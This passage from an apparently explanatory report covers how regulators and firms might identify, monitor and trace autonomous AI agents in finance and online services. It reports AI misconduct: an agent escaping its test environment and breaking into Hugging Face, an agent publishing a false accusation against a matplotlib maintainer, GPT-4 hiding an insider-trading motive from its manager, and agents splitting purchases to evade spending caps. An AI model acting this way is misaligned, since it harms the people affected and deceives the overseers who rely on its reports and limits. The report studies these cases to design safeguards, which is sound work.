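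There is good evidence that fully autonomous trading is still rare at regulated firms. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full version used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Some firms used more than one kind. Breeden also cited industry evidence that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Cost may slow adoption further. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, December 2025) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

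Language-model agents are not known to have caused a market crash, so the Bank's warnings rest on simulations, the speed at which models are improving and incidents elsewhere. This evidence is a reasonable basis for preparing controls, which are cheaper to install before thousands of firms depend on the agents, but a weaker basis for choosing which controls to use. The Bank is working on this through Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements that puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market.

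A market-wide kill switch would need particular care because someone would have to recognise within minutes that AI models were causing the problem, and stopping all trading would also block people who needed to sell for other reasons. A switch that stopped only AI agents would do less damage, but exchanges would first have to know which orders came from agents.

### Stages for consumer finance

The FCA, which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, offers something close to a staged route to market. The Star describes a sandbox for firms still experimenting and a live testing scheme for those ready to release a product. Taking part helps a firm collect evidence, but the firm still makes most of the decisions.

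In November 2026, the FCA set out what it expects of companies that release financial agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent moves money, arranges loans or gives financial advice. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from an agent, or from a wallet that an agent controls. A firm could set a low limit on such payments at first, though the FCA did not require one.

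The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, known as the Mills Review, expects consumers to adopt AI in stages, using it first to explain their options, then to recommend one, and eventually to act within agreed limits. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the last stage would require authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable.

In this account, consumers delegate more to agents as their trust grows, but trust is an unreliable guide to how much to delegate when harm is slow to appear. The office supplies firm, for example, would have trusted its agent most on day 90.

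### How operators can avoid the limits

The operator of a self-hosted agent can skip every stage. Nobody has to approve an OpenClaw installation, and the operator can give the agent whatever accounts, tools and money they choose on its first day. Provider previews don't limit the agent unless the provider also restricts the underlying model.

Other firms can still limit what an agent does on their systems. A card issuer can cap spending on a card, a broker can reject orders, and a code-hosting site can limit the number of submissions from a new account. Such limits worked on Moltbook, where agents adapted to them immediately.

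Spending caps protect the operator's money much better than they protect other people. An agent with $5 in its wallet can still publish a false accusation or send 30 poor submissions to a volunteer project. Limits on the number of posts and on what the agent may publish without review are useful against those harms, but the operator has less reason to set them than to cap spending.

Agents can also easily get around caps by splitting purchases. If a purchase above $100 needs approval, an agent can buy a $450 batch of supplies as five orders of $90. A limit on total daily spending with each seller would catch this. An operator who runs 50 agents, each with its own $1,000 cap, is harder to deal with and can spend $50,000 in total. Reid and colleagues propose limits for each group of cooperating agents as well as for each agent. They also describe a harder case, the Sybil attack, in which one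 party poses as many unrelated agents.

US derivatives regulators have dealt for decades with the risk that traders will open extra accounts to get around limits on the size of their positions. They generally add together the accounts that a trader owns or controls, so opening ten accounts doesn't multiply the limit by ten. They can do this because brokers check who their customers are. A bank could likewise apply one cap to all the agents that spend from a customer's account. Nobody can apply one cap to 50 crypto wallets without knowing that they have the same owner.

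## Identifying and monitoring agents after release

Not knowing who owns a wallet also makes it hard to trace a harm that has already happened. In the office supply example, a bill arrives on day 91 for a service contract that the agent accepted on its first day. The firm has to trace the bill back to that order, then find the other 61 contracts. It can do this only if somebody recorded the right details at the time and still has them.

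### What the records have to show

| Question | Record that answers it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An identifier for that agent, and for any agent that started it | Operator or provider |
| For whom? | The account, and the person or firm behind it | Provider, bank or platform |
| With what authority? | The mandate in force at that moment, and any human approval | Operator, plus the merchant and bank if the mandate was signed |
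| With which model and settings? | Model version, instructions, memory files and tools | Operator, and the provider for part of it |
| What did it read and do? | Time-stamped inputs, tool requests and results | Operator and provider, and each website for its own part |
| What was the outcome? | A receipt, a broker's confirmation or a copy of the post | Counterparty, bank, exchange or platform |

The best identifier depends on the harm. If a model tends to pay dishonest sellers twice, investigators need the model version, because every operator who uses that model has the same problem. If one person runs 50 agents to get around a spending cap, investigators need the owner's identity. Reid and colleagues also want identifiers that distinguish running copies of the same agent. They treat a log of the whole chain of actions as a basic control, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's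 standard requires such logs.

The agent must not be able to change the log of its actions. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite the files in its workspace, so a record it keeps there is only its own account of what happened.

The log also has to be kept for longer than the harm takes to appear. The EU's AI Act requires operators and providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would be enough for the service contract, but not for the volunteer who finds a false post after two years. US brokers must keep most trading records for three or six years, either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can restore the original. Ren and colleagues note that neither rule settles whether an agent's prompts and memory changes count as records. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading, so its logging duty may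 not apply to trading agents.

Privacy is a more serious reason than storage cost to delete an agent's logs early. An agent that makes 400 purchases a day and logs a megabyte for each would produce 146 gigabytes of logs in a year. Storing them would cost about $3 a month, at two cents per gigabyte per month.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out much of the thinking on identifying and monitoring agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

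An agent identifier is a credential that shows others that an agent is acting, and sometimes for whom. Its designers must choose which actions carry it, who can see it and whether it identifies one particular agent. It can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's model, tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. A regulator investigating a scam could then match the identifier on a payment to the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

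*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session, its own identifier. If an agent creates a hundred others to run an influence campaign, their identifiers should be traceable to the first agent. The identification scheme must also resist three kinds of forgery: altering an identifier on its way to the recipient, inventing one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong agent. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires tying the identifier to each message, since a thief could otherwise copy and reuse it like a password.

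Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen. It can hold a large payment until the user confirms it, and it doesn't require storing the data afterwards. But it can catch only problems that someone can recognise at that moment, so it may miss a service contract that looks like a discount. Monitoring several agents together can reveal more, because a transfer that is ordinary for one agent may be alarming if a thousand make it in the same minute.

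Activity logs preserve evidence for later investigation. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes clear only after years or when someone compares many companies. They conclude that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of two agents if one took over the other's work.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes these tools in a wider set of shared systems that it calls agent infrastructure. It compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing the driver. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner, and need not make the name public. Certification provides assurance about some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use.

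Website certification is a discouraging precedent for certifying agents. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A seal that is easy to get may be most useful to those who can't earn trust in other ways.

All three papers analyse designs without testing them on working agents. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact real people.

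### What companies and standards bodies are building

Cloudflare and other companies are introducing Web Bot Auth, which lets whoever runs an agent sign its web requests with a private key. The website checks the signature against a registered public key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that this authenticates the sender but doesn't show that a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key. This hardly matters for liability, because investigators can pursue the key holder either way, but it would matter on Moltbook, where researchers were trying to work out which posts came from people.

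*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes labels that also state whom the agent represents and what it intends to do. A token would link the agent to the user's existing account without revealing the user's name.

The card networks are adding similar credentials. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests so that a merchant can distinguish it from an unwanted bot and see whether it is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to the agent, which also lets the customer's bank see that an agent is paying. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials on opposite sides of the world asked in November how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. These credentials address part of that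 question by showing that the agent is genuine, but a mandate is needed to show what the customer allowed it to do.

Anyone can read the ERC-8004 registry, but few of its entries lead to working agents. An entry gives a wallet address, a payment address and a link to a description stored elsewhere, but not the owner's legal name. Xiong and colleagues explain that each entry is a token its owner can transfer, so a buyer could presumably acquire an agent's good ratings along with its identity. The registry clears the payment address after a transfer, and the blockchain keeps the history, so a careful reader could notice the change of owner. Another part of the system, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains the researchers studied in May 2026.

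The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common, voluntary guidance for AI agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper builds on existing login standards and concentrates on agents that businesses run themselves, so a standard based on it may not help a company assess agents run by others. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a wider initiative on agent standards.

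| System | What the other side sees | Who may be able to name the user | What stays hidden from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web traffic | Which company or operator sent the request | The signer, if it kept logs | The user's instructions |
| Card-network credential | That an approved agent is browsing or paying | The bank and the agent's provider | The conversation behind the purchase |
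| ERC-8004 entry | Wallet, declared services, ratings and past changes | Possibly an exchange that funded the wallet | The owner's name and the agent's instructions |
| Provider's log | Nothing, unless the provider shares it | The provider, if it verified the account | The prompts and the model's replies |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. A victim may be able to find the right company through a signature, but the company has no general duty to search its logs on the victim's behalf.

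### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent and asked its developer to correct the results. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 agents there was no information about outside testing.

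The results on identification were also poor. For 21 agents, no documentation showed that they disclose by default that they are AI. Websites could recognise seven agents from stable technical details that their developers had published, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Users of 12 agents could not monitor their usage, or only received a notice when they reached a limit.

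These counts describe what companies had published by the end of 2025, and some companies may have had safeguards they didn't document. The cut-off came a few weeks before OpenClaw became widely known. Staufer and colleagues also used different criteria from the earlier index of 67 agents, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend. Kolt suggests that governance institutions keep an index of their own. A regulator could require developers to answer, whereas researchers rely on voluntary replies, and only four developers gave this team substantive comments. An index of products still can't identify the particular agent that harmed someone.

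Websites can also try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each on a test website and compared them with 56 students. Some agents pasted blocks of text or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these behaviours detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. But the classifier was trained on the same seven agents, and developers could make later versions behave more like people. Recognising which agent is visiting also doesn't reveal who is using it.

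### What trading records leave out

Ren and colleagues reviewed what studies of trading agents record. They list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: the inputs and when they arrived, the agent's stated reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three of the five.

The agent's reasoning was among the details studies recorded most often, but it is weak evidence of why it acted. In one experiment, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Rerunning the decision may also be inconclusive. Across more than 4,700 repeat runs in another study, the most capable models gave the same result on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If the provider has since updated the model, a reviewer without the version number can't tell whether a different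 answer comes from chance or the update.

The largest gap in the reviewed studies is that none captured coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. The review covers published research, and trading firms may keep better private records, but those records wouldn't fill this gap because no single firm can see what other firms' agents are doing. The review's coding is also provisional.

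A standard measure of herding shows why one firm's records are not enough. It is

herding = |share of traders buying − usual share| − the gap expected by chance.

Suppose half of traders normally buy a certain share, but one day eight of the ten accounts at a firm buy it. The gap is 30 percentage points. Among ten independent traders, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 points in either direction, and a gap of at least 30 points about 11% of the time. If ten such firms pool their records and find that 80 of 100 accounts bought the share, the average gap expected from chance falls to about 4 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

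EU and UK firms must already give regulators a code in their transaction reports for any algorithm that made the investment decision. Each firm chooses its own codes, so regulators couldn't tell from them that two firms' agents use the same model. Adding the model's name to the reports would be a modest change and would let regulators check whether agents that reason similarly also make similar trades. Ren and colleagues suggest starting with public trading contests on blockchains, where anyone can verify the trades.

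### Why small losses go unreported

A regulator can combine incident reports only if people file them. The AI Incident Database and similar catalogues accept reports of many kinds of harm, but Chan and colleagues found no mechanism that commits governments or companies to respond to them.

Reporting laws mainly cover severe events. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. The first high-risk duties have been postponed and now apply from December 2027. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The two laws would not easily cover small losses spread across many people, such as overcharging 200,000 people by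 $3 each.

The buyers have little reason to report it themselves. In a 2021 study, the FTC economist Keith Anderson found that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

Even when people complain, the pattern can be hard to see. In the card scheme that the FTC took to court in 2010, the 78,724 disputes were spread over more than a hundred fake companies, so each company averaged only about four a week. A shared identifier would let a card network or regulator add such complaints together. A fraudster would try to get a new identifier for each company, but an honest shop with a faulty agent would have no reason to.

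Chan and colleagues propose letting agents file reports too. A shopping agent could compare every bill with its mandate and report a $3 difference with almost no effort, which would remove the main reason people don't bother. But an attacker could just as easily flood the system with false reports, so the body receiving them would need some proof that each came from a real customer.

Some failures cause no loss at first. In one set of attacks on trading agents described by Ren and colleagues, the median loss from a successful attack was zero. Monitoring that detects only losses would miss most of those attacks. Companies may fear that reporting such failures openly would damage their reputations. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses to encourage people to disclose near misses, could help.

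### Tracing the matplotlib attack

Someone who reports a harm may still not know whose agent caused it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who sees what the agent did, and the model's provider, who sees the account but not the effects. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity, but they identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

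The matplotlib attack was harder to trace, because the operator had switched between several providers' models.

| Party | What it could probably see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh and the other maintainers | The code, comments, blog posts and their timing | The operator, the model and the private instructions |
| GitHub | The same activity on its site, plus the account's email and internet addresses | Messages between the operator and the agent |
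| Provider whose model wrote the attack | The personality file, the rejection, the draft and any operator messages in that session | Sessions that ran on other providers' models |
| The other providers | Their own sessions | The attack, unless the agent's memory mentioned it |
| Operator | Everything, if they kept the logs | Copies and effects of the post elsewhere |

Switching providers hid the agent's full history, but probably not the most important part. The attack came about half an hour after the rejection, so one provider may well have handled both. OpenClaw loads the personality file at the start of a session, so that provider's log should contain the version of the file in use. The operator's short messages would have reached the model as ordinary input, so the log could show whether the operator had ordered the attack in that session, which the public record could not.

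Shambaugh had no access to such a log. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub and the providers to disclose what they held, but he would have needed to act quickly. OpenAI, for example, has normally deleted business customers' logs after 30 days.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to find the account. An authorised investigator puts a unique phrase where the agent will read it, then asks providers to search their logs for that phrase within a short period. MJ Rathbun kept submitting code after the attack, so a maintainer could have included a reference number in a reply. The investigator would have needed to ask every provider, and only the one running the agent at that moment would have found a match.

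Some operators rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which would remove a reference number. In those cases, the investigator plants a combination of ordinary features, such as a topic and a tone. If each of five features appears independently in 10% of sessions, all five appear together by chance in one in 100,000 sessions. A search of 200,000 sessions would return about two false matches, few enough for a person to check.

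The researchers report near-perfect detection of exact phrases when the operator isn't trying to hide. They tested the method largely on synthetic conversations and sample web pages. It works only if providers agree to search. The agent must also still be running, so the method would not help someone who discovers a false post two years later.

### Privacy, exclusion and evasion

A detailed log of a personal agent's activity may reveal private details about its user, such as what they bought, whom they wrote to and which illness they asked about. Governments could demand this log, and thieves could steal it. Compulsory identification could also expose whistleblowers and others who need to remain anonymous.

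Chan and colleagues would limit how much detail the logs contain and who can see them. A researcher might see only totals, while an investigator would need a strong reason to see a named person's records. Their 2025 paper suggests that an intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would hide users' identities from ordinary websites, but the intermediary would become an attractive target. Payments are the easiest place to start, because banks already know their customers and keep records.

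Identifiers could also strengthen dominant platforms. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few approved providers, users may have to choose one of those providers, even if its agent favours the provider's own products or works badly in the user's language. An identifier also makes an agent easier to block, a risk Perplexity faced when Amazon asked it to label its shopping agent. If a platform blocks every agent that identifies itself, even honest developers have a reason not to identify theirs.

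*Visibility into AI Agents* cites Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. A similar body could issue identifiers to small developers and people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues would still let agents without identifiers use a service, perhaps with lower limits. These measures would lower the cost of an identifier, but they wouldn't stop a platform from rejecting a competitor's agent. Preventing that would require a rule on fair access, at least for large platforms.

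The hardest objection to answer is that the worst operators won't take part. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no provider to keep logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. Chan and colleagues reply that these agents still need other people's services. A bank can refuse a payment from an unidentified agent, and a cloud company can ask a customer with thousands of agents what safeguards it uses. The law could also encourage careful people to keep proper records by reducing the liability of operators who do.

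This reply is convincing for agents that use bank accounts and brokers, which already require operators to prove their identity. It is weaker for agents that pay from a crypto wallet or post through a browser as if they were people. The only evidence about those agents may come from the people and other agents they deal with, so Chan and colleagues see incident reports as a way to monitor agents that no company can watch.
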